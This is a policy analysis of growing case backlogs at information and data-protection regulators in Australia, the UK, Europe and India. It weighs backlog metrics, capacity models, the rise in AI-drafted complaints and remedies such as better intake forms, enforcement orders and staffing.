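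The effect is clearer over three years. The figures for the first two years in the table below come from the OAIC's *Annual report 2024–25* (2025). The 2025–26 intake and closures are the sum of the April to June figures and the nine-month totals from the OAIC's June report on its contact with the public (2026). The clearance times are pending reviews divided by the year's closures. The result for 2025–26 is 12.5 months instead of 14.5 because the office closed reviews faster earlier in the year.

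| Year to 30 June | Received | Closed | Pending at end | Clearance time | Average time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 1,766 | 1,748 | 2,027 | 13.9 months | 15.5 months |
| 2024–25 | 2,136 | 2,470 | 1,693 | 8.2 months | 13.5 months |
| 2025–26 | 3,023 | 2,311 | 2,413 | 12.5 months | 7.0 months |

In 2024–25 the OAIC reduced its pending reviews for the first time since 2014–15, partly by closing 805 that were more than a year old. Closing these kept the average time to close high. The following year it closed only about 390 reviews that old, and the average nearly halved even though the clearance time rose by half.

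A regulator judged on this average has a reason to leave old cases alone. If the OAIC had closed another 100 three-year-old reviews in 2025–26, its average would have risen from 7.0 to 8.2 months, even though 100 more people would have had an outcome. The share of reviews closed within 12 months has the same weakness. That share rose from 67% in 2024–25 to 83% in 2025–26, against a target of 80%.

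The office used these figures to account for its performance. In an opening statement to a Senate committee in February 2026, the OAIC (2026) reported that it was closing 80% of reviews within 12 months despite a 55% rise in applications, and that the "case age profile" had fallen to 8.1 months. That phrase sounds like the age of open cases, but the number fits the average time to close. The June report also highlighted the fall from 13.5 to 7.2 months. Service did improve for new applicants, and by the end of June the office had closed 625 of the 1,515 reviews it had received since January. But legislators could not tell from the average that older cases were accumulating.

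Three other measures are harder to distort in this way.

The age of pending cases is the most direct measure of a backlog, since a case counts for as long as it stays open. CEPEJ's glossary sorts pending cases into age bands, the last of which is more than 36 months. Measured against its 12-month target, the OAIC's backlog in June was 1,021 of its 2,413 pending reviews. The number of reviews over a year old is more useful than their share of all pending reviews, which fell slightly, from 43% to 42%, because so many new ones had arrived.

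Clearance time is based on every open case, but a body can shorten it by closing easy ones. In the June quarter, 88 of the OAIC's closures were applications outside its jurisdiction. Excluding those closures, the clearance time would have been about 17.6 months.

The share of each year's intake that is still open covers everyone who applied that year, so it doesn't depend on how quickly the body dealt with later applicants. At the end of June, 59% of the reviews received in 2026 were still open. For earlier years, one can track the reviews that were open on a particular date. IDM's *Commissioner Grilled on Five Year FOI Backlog* reports that on 29 February 2024 the OAIC had 692 open reviews from 2023 and 566 from 2022. By June 2026, 28 months later, 226 of the 2023 reviews (about a third) and 118 of the 2022 reviews (about a fifth) were still open.

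CEPEJ's *The «Backlog Reduction Tool»* recommends using several measures together to diagnose a delay, including the clearance rate, disposition time and the age of pending cases. However, none of the measures described here separates rulings from other outcomes, such as withdrawals by applicants, which accounted for nearly half of the reviews that the OAIC closed in the June quarter.

### One-off gains and continuing growth

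In 2024–25 the OAIC set up a surge team, which helped it close 41% more reviews than the year before. Extra staff raise capacity once, so if intake keeps growing, intake eventually reaches the new capacity.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works out how long such gains last for institutions that review work from the public, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Naito is concerned that generative AI makes submissions easier to produce, while people still have to check them. The load on reviewers is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. Naito assumes that this load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, so the load always overtakes capacity eventually, however large the initial margin.

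The margin between capacity and load has surprisingly little effect on when the load overtakes capacity. If capacity is fixed, this happens after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is capacity divided by the initial load and g is the load's annual growth rate. Doubling capacity therefore adds ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years, or 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year. At that rate, even permanently cutting the load by 95% adds only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% makes the remaining time almost twice as long, and if growth stops, the load never catches up. Hiring can keep capacity ahead of the load only if the number of reviewers grows by at least the same percentage as the load every year.

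Naito's examples of measures that reduce growth are limits on how many submissions each person may make and caps on the total admitted for review. If demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, however, a cap keeps the queue short only by admitting an ever smaller share of submissions. Naito accepts that limits per person are much harder to justify in court proceedings, where access is a right. The same objection applies to such limits under laws that give everyone a right to information or to complain.

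Naito describes the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The simulations assume that the number of submissions grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time per submission by 10% to 40%, but Naito has no direct evidence for the range for time per submission. The Australian data support some of the model's assumptions better than others.

Growth in intake is the explanation that best fits the backlog at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Review applications have risen by an average of 12% a year since the OAIC opened in 2010, according to Government Career's *FOI backlog tackled*. They rose by 7% in 2023–24, 21% in 2024–25 and 42% in 2025–26. The requests that lead to these reviews are also increasing. Australian agencies received a record 43,456 in 2024–25, according to the OAIC's *Annual report 2024–25 Volume 2*. Requests to British central government, by contrast, fell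 by 10% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026).

The assumption that submitters drive the growth fits less well. Reviews of cases where an agency had missed its deadline rose from 1,064 in 2023–24 to 1,688 in 2024–25, while all other reviews fell from 702 to 448. The whole increase that year therefore came from late agencies, and it could reverse if they caught up. Closures rose by 41% in one year and fell by 6% in the next, which suggests that capacity did not grow by a steady amount either. The caseload reports do not include the hours staff spend on a review, so they cannot show whether the work per case is growing.

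The effect of extra capacity depends on how fast intake grows. Suppose the OAIC doubled its closures to 1,000 a quarter and kept them there. If intake stayed at 817 a quarter, the office would clear every pending review in a little over three years. If intake grew by 12% a year, it would overtake closures after about 21 months, and pending reviews would fall only to roughly 1,800 before rising again. If intake grew by 42% a year, as it did in 2025–26, it would overtake closures in about seven months.

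## Why cases arrive, and how to have fewer

Extra capacity lasts longest when intake grows slowly, but intake has jumped in Europe as well as in Australia. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received 76,743 data-protection complaints in the year to March 2026, up from 42,315 the year before, according to its *Performance overview*. Freedom-of-information complaints rose from 7,369 to 10,713. Staff could not keep up, and the ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) shows that open data-protection cases nearly doubled over the year to 31,321, while open freedom-of-information cases more than doubled to 3,505. By then, freedom-of-information complaints without priority were waiting more than nine months to reach a caseworker.

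Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed more cases in 2025 than in 2024 but still fell further behind, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026). The Scottish Information Commissioner, who decides freedom-of-information appeals, did too, according to Scottish Legal News' *Surge in FOI appeals prompts warning*. The table also includes the Australian regulator's reviews.

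| Body and year | New cases | Change | Closed | Change | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Data Protection Commission, 2025 | 16,160 | +45% | 11,734 | +12% | 73% |
| Scottish Information Commissioner, 2025–26 | 1,084 | +83% | 891 | +14% | 82% |
| Australian regulator (reviews), 2025–26 | 3,023 | +42% | 2,311 | −6% | 76% |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission was on course to pass 20,000 cases in 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). Formal complaints to the Dutch data-protection authority rose by 93% in 2025, to 5,077, according to Linklaters. The authority also received 6,052 less formal tips. In Germany, complaints rose by 58% in Hesse, to 6,070, and by over 90% in Baden-Württemberg, to 7,673, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*.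 Berlin's authority received 8,436 submissions between January and November 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. Only 2,644 were formal complaints, and nearly all the rest were requests for advice, according to heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*.

At EU level, most of the additional complaints went to the wrong body. Agence Europe reports that only 133 of the complaints the European Data Protection Supervisor received in 2025 were admissible, 5% of the total and about 25 more than in 2024. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose from 2,264 to 3,490 (European Ombudsman, 2026), and roughly 860 of the 1,226 extra complaints fell outside its mandate. These are quick to close, but the Ombudsman's staff still have to read each one, and they reply in the complainant's language and suggest another body where they can.

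### What chatbots do to a complaint

Many of these authorities name AI as a cause of the rise. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes three burdens of dealing with a public body: learning the rules, doing the paperwork and putting up with the stress. A chatbot can reduce all three, and it can also tell people that an authority exists. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, says chatbots make her office more visible to people seeking help, and the European Ombudsman believes the same has happened at its office.

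Reading a complaint has not become easier in the same way. UK practitioners told the ICO that AI-assisted requests can be very long and repetitive, ask for more than the requester needs and make the actual need hard to identify. Some Irish complainants paste in a chatbot's whole response, including their own prompt. Dale Sunderland, one of the Irish commissioners, said staff then have to work out what the person is actually complaining about. Kamp's office has received invented court rulings and references to legal literature that does not exist. Caseworkers have to search for an unfamiliar ruling before dismissing it, which takes far longer than generating it did. Schmitz and colleagues report that some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

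The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance for UK public authorities dated 22 October, confirms that a request written with AI is as valid as any other, even if it cites non-existent cases. Authorities can still ask the requester to clarify, and they can refuse repeated or disruptive requests as vexatious. They can also refuse a request that would cost more than the legal limit, as long as they help the requester to narrow it. The ICO offers wording for their websites that asks people to check that they want everything in an AI-drafted request.

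The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (11 November 2026) says the same rule covers people's requests for their own personal data. Organisations need only make a reasonable and proportionate search, and they can take longer over a complex request. The ICO also warns that AI may put the wrong correspondence address in a request, so an organisation that relies on it could send someone's personal data to a stranger. The Law Society Gazette's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that the EU's highest court has held that organisations may reject access requests as excessive only in exceptional cases.

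The ICO notes that AI can also help people who file complaints, by giving them the confidence to make a request when they are unsure how to or what to ask for. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, an essay on American lawsuits, objects to calling such people a burden, since they are using the one resource they can afford. The Scottish figures give this view some support. In the year that appeals rose by 83%, the commissioner found wholly or partly for the requester in 77% of formal decisions. However, only 301 of the 891 closed cases ended in a formal decision, so the quality of the others is unknown.

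Better writing doesn't necessarily make a case stronger. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined complaints that people without lawyers had filed in US federal courts and flagged those written in a style typical of AI. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities and came more often from first-time filers. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, against 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints did not win more often. Drafting help may be more useful at an oversight body than in court. A data-protection complainant doesn't have to plead a legal case, because the authority is supposed to look into the facts, so the main benefit is that more people manage to start a complaint.

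### How much of the rise is due to AI

Most of the evidence that AI increases caseloads consists of statements by the authorities themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges in demand for public services, in 11 countries, that an official or a reputable outside source had attributed to AI. Officials made the attribution in 58 of them. Because the dataset includes only surges attributed to AI, it can't show how often AI causes a surge, and Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Some of the surges began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An authority that is missing its targets also has an interest in blaming a cause outside its control.

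*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of US federal civil cases involving people without lawyers rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before the AI period, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The rise in cases was concentrated in areas such as consumer credit, where a complaint is mainly a well-organised account of the facts, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. This is the pattern one would expect if AI drafting caused the rise.

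Cohen-Sasson found nearly the same increase in about 2.8 million filings. The self-represented share of plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about three points a year afterwards. In two large case categories, 13.9% of the freely written complaints filed since the release showed signs of AI drafting, after adjusting for false positives.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after the release, 2,271 more than before, so the extra cases were about 35% of the new total. If the 13.9% share held for every kind of case, and nobody would have filed a flagged complaint without AI, AI drafting would account for roughly two-fifths of the increase. The true figure could be lower because some of those people would have sued anyway, or higher because a detector misses anyone who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote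 the complaint alone.

Georgetown Law's essay offers other explanations, including rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. It also notes that the rise began in 2021. Cohen-Sasson's data partly support this. The self-represented share averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release but had reached 13.06% in the last four quarters of that period. It was 19.59% in the last four quarters of the study, so most of the growth came after the release. The essay also questions the detector that Shah and Levy used, because the benchmark they cited for its accuracy did not test it on legal text. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says no analysis has yet proved that AI caused the filings, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He notes that self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 recession.

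Neither study covers an oversight body, and no authority appears to have published a count of its complaints that contain AI text. The best substitute is probably the misdirected complaints at EU level. Chatbots that recommend the wrong office would explain why thousands wrote to one that supervises only the EU's own institutions. Debt or lax enforcement might lead more people to complain, but neither explains why they chose that office. Easier drafting does not raise demand everywhere, since requests to British central government have fallen. AI is probably a large part of the recent rise in complaints in Europe, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share.

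### Silence, refusals and weak enforcement

Many complaints reach regulators because an organisation answered a request late or not at all. Unanswered requests for personal data were among the most common issues at the Irish commission in 2025. Most Dutch complaints concerned people's rights under data-protection law, above all the rights to see and erase their data. The Dutch authority found that organisations regularly answered access requests late or not at all. In Australia, the whole increase in reviews in 2024–25 came from agencies being late.

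In Scotland, public bodies received 13% more freedom of information requests in 2025–26, while appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner rose by 83%. Appeals per 1,000 requests went from 6.0 to 9.7. At the old rate, the commissioner would have received about 670 appeals instead of 1,084, so most of the growth came from people being more willing to challenge the answers they got, or from worse answers. David Hamilton, the commissioner, mentions AI and recent cases that drew public attention, such as NHS Fife's handling of an employment tribunal.

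A single event or industry can also raise the totals. Over 400 people complained to the Dutch authority about one data breach at a medical laboratory, and they made up more than half of the healthcare complaints the authority received that year. In Hesse, complaints about credit bureaus rose from 503 to 1,613, which accounted for about half of the state's total increase. AI may have helped people write these complaints, but it doesn't explain why so many were about one industry.

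David Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, blames weak enforcement for the rise in UK data-protection complaints. Writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, he notes that complaints were broadly stable from 2018 and began to climb in 2023, after the ICO had moved away from formal penalties. The ICO's fines peaked at almost £40 million in 2020/21. In 2024/25 it issued two fines under the UK GDPR, compared with more than 200 in countries such as Germany and Spain, and its reprimands had also declined. He argues that organisations that expect no penalty stop taking people's rights seriously, and more people complain as a result.

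The timing fits the argument, and so does the number of complaints about unanswered requests. The following year is harder to explain, because the ICO issued £33.8 million in fines in 2025/26, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026*, and complaints still rose by 81%. One year may be too short for organisations to respond, and a single fine of £14.47 million on Reddit made up over 40% of the total, so most organisations had little reason to feel more at risk. A more serious problem is that complaints also rose sharply where enforcement was stronger. Ireland's commission imposed €530.8 million in fines in 2025, and complaints in Hesse and Baden-Württemberg rose steeply despite Germany's many fines. Weak enforcement may help to explain why complaints started rising in the UK in 2023, but not why they rose sharply in several countries at once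 in 2025.

The length of the queue may also affect how many cases arrive. The American legal scholar George Priest argued in 1989 that delay discourages people from suing, so when a court adds judges and shortens its queue, people who would have settled or given up decide to sue, and the delay grows back. Australia's experience is consistent with this. Its regulator cut its pending reviews in 2024–25 and then received 42% more applications. But in the UK, intake rose by 81% while waits were getting longer, so delay evidently did not deter many people. Priest was writing about lawsuits, in which waiting costs the parties money, whereas a complaint to a regulator is usually free and the complainant loses little by waiting.

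### Complaining to the organisation first

Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have had a duty to handle data-protection complaints themselves, which is meant to settle disputes before they reach the regulator, the ICO. No figures on its effect appear to be public yet. A shorter queue would not prove that organisations were resolving more disputes, because the ICO also began to change how it handles complaints in early 2026, and its proposals included recording many of them without an investigation. In 2025/26 the ICO also ran a pilot that monitored 19 organisations to improve their performance, and its *Objective 1* (2026) promises results later in 2026.

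Online platforms offer the best evidence of what an internal review stage can achieve. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let users contest decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. No outside body could have heard even a small fraction of those disputes. Many of the reversals, though, probably corrected simple mistakes by automated systems, which are easy to fix on a second look.

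An internal complaint stage works less well when the company doesn't respond. A company that ignored a request for data may also ignore the complaint about it, and the complainant then reaches the regulator a month or more later with the same problem.

A law could require AI developers to answer written objections to redactions in their disclosures within a fixed time. California's SB 53 already makes developers describe the justification for each redaction, so they would have the material for a reply. Developers would probably withdraw some careless redactions at this stage. If a developer kept a redaction, the reviewer would start with both sides' arguments on file.

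### Better forms, and fees

In October 2025 the European Ombudsman's office stopped registering complaints that arrived by email. It now sends a standard reply that explains its mandate and directs people to an online form. Complaints outside the mandate fell from about 67% of the total in the first ten months of the year to 47% in November and December, according to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If complaints within the mandate kept arriving at the same rate, the number outside it fell by more than half.

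Part of that fall comes from a change in counting, because the office no longer counts emails from people who then give up. Nobody knows how many of those people had a valid complaint. Even so, the measure was cheap and had an immediate effect. The AI Office's web form could work similarly by asking early which system the complaint concerns and directing people to the right national authority before they write anything long.

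Fees are a cruder filter. The Australian government has considered bringing back charges for information requests in response to AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added a fee or similar obstacle in 14 of the 84 cases they studied, because it is the fastest response available. Fees burden poorer people most and do not shorten the complaints that still arrive. They may not hold numbers down for long either. Filing a case in a US federal court costs $405, yet self-represented cases there still rose. A Dutch reform targeted the incentive more narrowly by stopping intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, while leaving owners free to object themselves.

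### Publishing before anyone asks

If information is already public, nobody has to request it or appeal against a refusal. In Scotland, 85% of requests led to the release of some or all of the information, so public bodies could probably have published some of it in advance. The share that would have interested anyone other than the requester is unknown.

Complaints sometimes lead public bodies to publish more. After the European Ombudsman looked into a refusal to release an assessment of a project in Nairobi, the European Investment Bank agreed to publish its environmental and social assessments for many projects outside the EU before its board decides on funding. The EU's cybersecurity agency now gives requesters a list of the documents it has identified when it can release few or none of them. In the UK, Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO has issued advice on using disclosure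 platforms to manage requests. None of these bodies has said how many disputes the changes prevented.

A dispute over access to a document can also continue after publication, with the redactions now at issue. A journalist asked the European Commission for the report in which the social media platform X assessed the risks of its service. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an investigation. X then published the report itself with redactions. The Ombudsman still found maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the document with a view to giving the widest possible access, perhaps including the passages X had removed.

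The same is likely to happen with AI. California's and New York's laws already require developers to publish safety documents without a request, so there will be few disputes over whether a document should be public and more over what is missing from it. Developers could prevent some of these disputes by stating the approximate length and subject of each removed passage, as the cybersecurity agency's lists do for whole documents. Readers could then judge whether a gap was worth challenging.

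### Orders against late authorities

A regulator can deal with many late answers at once by acting against the organisation that caused them. In 2025/26 the ICO issued eight enforcement notices to public authorities whose backlogs totalled almost 2,500 information requests, or about 310 per notice. If all those requesters had complained, the ICO would have received nearly a quarter more freedom-of-information complaints. Most people who wait for a late answer never complain, so the actual reduction was smaller. The ICO has issued 24 such notices and 36 practice recommendations since 2022, but complaints have still reached a record high. Some of the notices may have worked, but there are too few to affect the total much.

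The Dutch authority is trying a similar approach in data protection. In early 2026 it opened a formal investigation into how organisations handle access requests and planned to decide over the summer whether fines were necessary. It had already sent more than 200 warning letters about cookie banners, after receiving over 400 complaints and tips about tracking software.

Orders of this kind suit AI disclosures particularly well. Each dispute over a request for personal data needs its own answer because it concerns one person. But a developer's safety report is the same for everyone, so a single ruling on a redaction would settle every reader's complaint about it. Similarly, a model's provider owes technical documentation to the companies building on its model, and if ten of them complained to the AI Office about the same missing document, the Office would need to decide only once. Explanations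 of individual decisions, such as rejecting a job application, are more like personal data. An authority would save work on these mainly by ordering an employer to clear all its overdue explanations, as the ICO did with Bristol City Council's requests.

### Outside dispute bodies

The Digital Services Act also created a new kind of reviewer. Private or public organisations that meet standards of independence and expertise can be certified to decide disputes between users and platforms. Platforms pay for the service, which is generally free for users. Nine bodies are certified, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Their decisions are not binding, although platforms must engage with them in good faith.

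The bodies can grow quickly because their income rises with the number of cases. Stieffatre reports that they examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Between April 2025 and March 2026, one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received over 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days each on average. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) also shows that it received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first.

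Few of those decisions were on the merits. In 72% of cases the platform did not send the disputed content within 30 days, so the Appeals Centre found for the user by default. In the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but had reviewed the content in fewer than 150. Here, lack of access to evidence limits how many cases can be decided on the merits, so more reviewers would only produce default decisions faster.

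A ruling in the user's favor also changes little if the platform ignores it. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok carried out close to 90% of the recommendations made by User Rights, a Berlin body, while Meta's platforms carried out about 13%. User Rights had more success before any ruling, by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. This resolved 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another.

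These bodies have probably not taken work away from courts or regulators. Few people would sue over a deleted post, and the rapid growth suggests that most disputes had nowhere to go before. User Rights had to turn away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received.

A similar body for AI disclosures could charge developers for its work and hire the specialists that public authorities struggle to find, but it would depend on developers for evidence. If a developer refused to show it the full text of a redacted report, deciding for the reader by default would not reveal the text. The law would have to require developers to give the reviewer the unredacted text and let an authority penalise those who refused. Default decisions would be more useful in disputes over technical documentation. A company that builds on a model knows roughly which information it lacks, so the reviewer could recommend, without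 seeing that information, that the provider supply it. The provider could still refuse unless the recommendation became binding.

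## Staff, vacancies and money

Better forms and outside dispute bodies can reduce the number of cases, but each remaining case takes staff time. The number of cases a body can decide in a year depends on how many posts it has filled, how many hours each person has for casework and how many hours a case takes. The law may also limit this number by letting only a few people sign decisions.

In an invented example, a body receives 10,000 complaints a year, each complaint takes 12 hours, and a caseworker works 1,400 hours a year. The complaints need 120,000 hours of work, or 86 people. Those 86 would have no spare time, and waits grow steeply as a body nears full capacity. To keep its staff 85% occupied, the body would need 101 people. The result depends heavily on the hours per case, which few authorities publish. At eight hours per case, the body would need 68 people at the same occupancy.

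Recruits also need time to learn the job. If 15% of the staff leave every year and each replacement does half the normal work in the first year, the body needs about 109 people, and more if experienced colleagues spend much time on training. A government that multiplied complaints by hours and funded 86 posts would leave the body more than a fifth short of the staff it needs.

The rules on who may decide vary. Caseworkers at the UK regulator can issue decision notices on its behalf, so hiring more of them lets it decide more cases. In Australia, only the commissioners can make the final ruling on a freedom-of-information review. Extra staff there can prepare files and help the two sides settle, but a few people still have to make every ruling. India has a similar rule, and its commissions have often had very few commissioners.

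### India's empty seats

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 created a Central Information Commission for the national government and a commission for each state. They hear direct complaints and second appeals, while a senior official in the authority concerned handles first appeals. Each commission has a chief and up to ten other commissioners, who usually decide cases alone. A committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and a cabinet minister chooses the central commissioners, and similar committees choose those in the states.

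Satark Nagrik Sangathan, an Indian transparency group, collects figures from India's information commissions every year by filing information requests with them. Its *Report Card of Information Commissions in India 2024-25* (2026) counts 413,972 pending cases at 29 commissions on 30 June 2025, up from 218,347 at 26 commissions in March 2019. The group estimates the wait for a new case as the time a commission would need to clear its pending cases at the rate it closed them over the previous year.

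| Commission | Pending, June 2025 | Closed in the year | Closed per commissioner | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra | 95,340 | 38,410 | 6,984 | 2 years 6 months |
| Chhattisgarh | 34,147 | 3,078 | 1,606 | 11 years 1 month |
| Central | 24,102 | 18,931 | 6,310 | 1 year 3 months |
| Telangana | 18,192 | 624 | 624 | 29 years 2 months |
| Madhya Pradesh | 17,940 | 2,450 | 817 | 7 years 4 months |
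| Punjab | 14,376 | 2,065 | 477 | 7 years |
| Tripura | 368 | 16 | 32 | 23 years |

The longest waits partly reflect months in which nobody was in office. Telangana's commission had no members from February 2023 until May 2025, when six people joined, so its 624 closures took place in less than two months. At that pace, the six would close about 3,700 cases in a full year, and the estimated wait would be about five years instead of 29. They would still close fewer cases than the 4,584 the commission registered in 2024–25.

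Six commissions had no members for part of the period between July 2024 and October 2025, and two of them, in Jharkhand and Himachal Pradesh, were still empty at the end of it. Jharkhand's had been empty since May 2020. The state assembly had not recognised a leader of the opposition, so the selection committee could not meet. In January 2025 the Supreme Court told the largest opposition party to nominate someone to the committee and set a nine-week limit for the whole selection, but nine months later the seats were still empty. Jharkhand's commission has also stopped registering appeals, so its official total stays at 7,728 however many people have been refused information since.

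The vacancies saved very little money. Eight seats at the Central Information Commission were empty from November 2023. At a commissioner's salary of 225,000 rupees a month, filling them would have cost 21.6 million rupees a year, roughly a quarter of a million US dollars. Most vacancies came from routine retirements, whose dates the government knew years ahead. Satark Nagrik Sangathan suspects that some governments leave seats empty on purpose to weaken the law, but its evidence is the pattern of delay, which would look much the same if governments were merely slow.

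In 2019 the national government cut commissioners' terms from five years to three, which will make vacancies harder to manage. A full commission of 11 now has to fill three or four seats in an average year, up from about two.

The count of pending cases is only approximate. In 2024–25, 27 commissions registered 241,751 cases and closed 182,165 with an order, so their pending cases should have risen by almost 60,000. The total for all 29 commissions rose by only 8,463. Maharashtra accounts for much of the gap. It reported 95,340 pending cases, but its other figures imply about 125,100. Cases that the commission returned to applicants without an order may explain part of the difference. If every case that left Maharashtra's queue counted as closed, the wait there would be about 17 months instead of two and a half years, but many of those applicants would have had no ruling.

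By 30 June 2026 the total had fallen to about 385,000 at 28 commissions, according to a report on the group's next survey by Jagran (2026), a Hindi news outlet. Some of the fall may be due to the missing commission. The estimated waits were 19 years and eight months in Tripura, 19 years and two months in Madhya Pradesh and 18 years in Chhattisgarh.

Empty seats no longer seem to be the main reason for delays in Tripura, whose commission got a chief on 31 December 2024. It registers about 58 cases a year, so an estimated wait of nearly 20 years implies that it decided only about 20 in the year to June 2026. At the Central Information Commission's working norm of 3,200 cases a year for each commissioner, one person could have cleared Tripura's 368 pending cases in about six weeks. In Madhya Pradesh, if intake stayed at its earlier level, the new estimate implies that closures fell by almost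 half, to about 1,300.

Commissioners' output varies widely, even within one commission. In Karnataka, one commissioner closed 358 appeals in five months, while another closed 12,325 in ten, or nearly 60 every working day. The first commissioner's output suggests a lack of effort or support, and the second's pace leaves only minutes for each case. Of the 27 commissions that answered the group's question, only the central one had a norm for how many cases a commissioner should decide, adopted in 2011.

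Commissioners also depend on staff to register appeals, schedule hearings and send out orders. Nearly 70% of staff posts at Maharashtra's commission were vacant, according to the minutes of a 2023 meeting there. Karnataka's chief commissioner told the Supreme Court in 2021 that the commission had too few staff, and that some of those it hired through contractors lacked the training for the job.

### Full strength and a longer queue

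The Central Information Commission is a good test of what filling vacancies can do. It had only two commissioners from September 2025 until 15 December, when a new chief, Raj Kumar Goyal, and eight other commissioners took their oaths. This brought it to its full 11 members for the first time since 2016, according to Rediff's *31,000 RTI Appeals Await New CIC* (2025).

The commission's backlog kept growing, from 32,232 cases in early January 2026 (Mohan 2026, *CIC's Massive Backlog*) to 40,083 on 12 August (The Wire 2026). Lokesh Batra, a retired naval officer who tracks the commission's data, calculated that pending cases rose by 9,378 between 1 January and 12 October (Jagran). That is about 1,000 a month, compared with about 1,350 a month in the second half of 2025, when most seats were empty.

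Much of the reason is higher intake. The commission received 20,163 appeals in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,880 a month. In 2024–25 it registered about 1,690 appeals and complaints a month. The government may have caused some of this increase. *Indians demand more info than ever* (Mohan, 2026) reports that ministries have been turning down requests on grounds of personal data and national security. An amendment that took effect in 2025 exempts all personal information from disclosure, where officials previously had to weigh privacy against the public interest. People who had given up on a nearly empty commission may also have started to appeal again, which would fit George Priest's argument about courts.

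At the norm of 3,200 cases each, a full commission of eleven could close 35,200 a year, or about 2,930 a month. That would have been just enough to keep up with new appeals, with no capacity left for complaints or the existing queue. The Act does not allow a twelfth commissioner, so the queue could have shrunk only if commissioners had worked faster or fewer appeals had come in.

The commissioners did not reach the norm. They closed 11,903 appeals in the seven months, about 1,700 a month. In 2024–25, when the commission had three members on average, it closed about 1,580 cases a month. If complaints added a tenth to the 2026 figure, the commission closed less than a fifth more cases a month with nearly four times as many members. The appointments did help compared with December 2025, when the commission heard only 814 cases, but much less than the number of new commissioners would suggest.

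Nine of the 11 were new, so inexperience is a possible explanation, though the new chief's figures show no sign that he got faster with experience. Goyal closed 164 appeals in January, 198 in March, 189 in June and 146 in July, while the number assigned to him rose from 313 to 464. A chief also runs the organisation, so the other newcomers may have improved more than he did.

The number of support staff may have limited closures more than the number of commissioners did. In July 2024 the commission had filled 146 of its 160 support posts (Central Information Commission, 2024), or about 49 for each of its three commissioners. With 11 commissioners and the same staff, there would be about 13 each. If staffing capped the number of files the office could process each month, adding commissioners would hardly change total closures, which is roughly what happened. This explanation is plausible but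 unproven, because the commission has not published staff numbers for 2026 alongside its closures.

The new commissioners may also have spent longer on each case. The three in office in 2024–25 each closed 6,310 cases a year, which allows about 13 minutes per case in a working year of 1,400 hours. Mohan, an activist who writes about the commission, reports that it scheduled hearings for two to five minutes each. Slower, more careful work would benefit applicants, but it would look like a fall in productivity if measured by cases closed.

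The commission's website figures for August may be incomplete. The Wire reported that commissioners had closed only three appeals in the first 12 days of the month. News On AIR's *CIC clarifies disposal of 768 cases up to August 12* (2026) gives the commission's reply that it had disposed of 768 cases in that time, and that the website data had stopped at 1 August because of an upgrade. The figures for January to July are unaffected. At the rate for those months, the appeals pending in August would take about 21 months to clear. Satark Nagrik Sangathan estimated 15 months for June 2025, when the commission had three members.

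Odisha seems to have done better after appointing a chief and three more commissioners in April 2025. OrissaPOST reports that disposals then rose sharply and that the commission cleared every case from 2021 and 2022. But the commission had sent notices that it would close 6,000 of those cases unless the applicants asked to continue, so part of the rise came from cases whose applicants did not reply.

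The nine commissioners who joined the central commission together will probably all leave in December 2028, when their three-year terms end, although some may retire earlier. To avoid another gap, the government would have to choose most of a new commission during 2028.

### Fewer staff at US agencies

The number of full-time freedom-of-information staff at 25 large US federal agencies fell by 16% in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, and the backlog of requests at those agencies rose by 27%. Across the whole government, agencies received and processed record numbers of requests.

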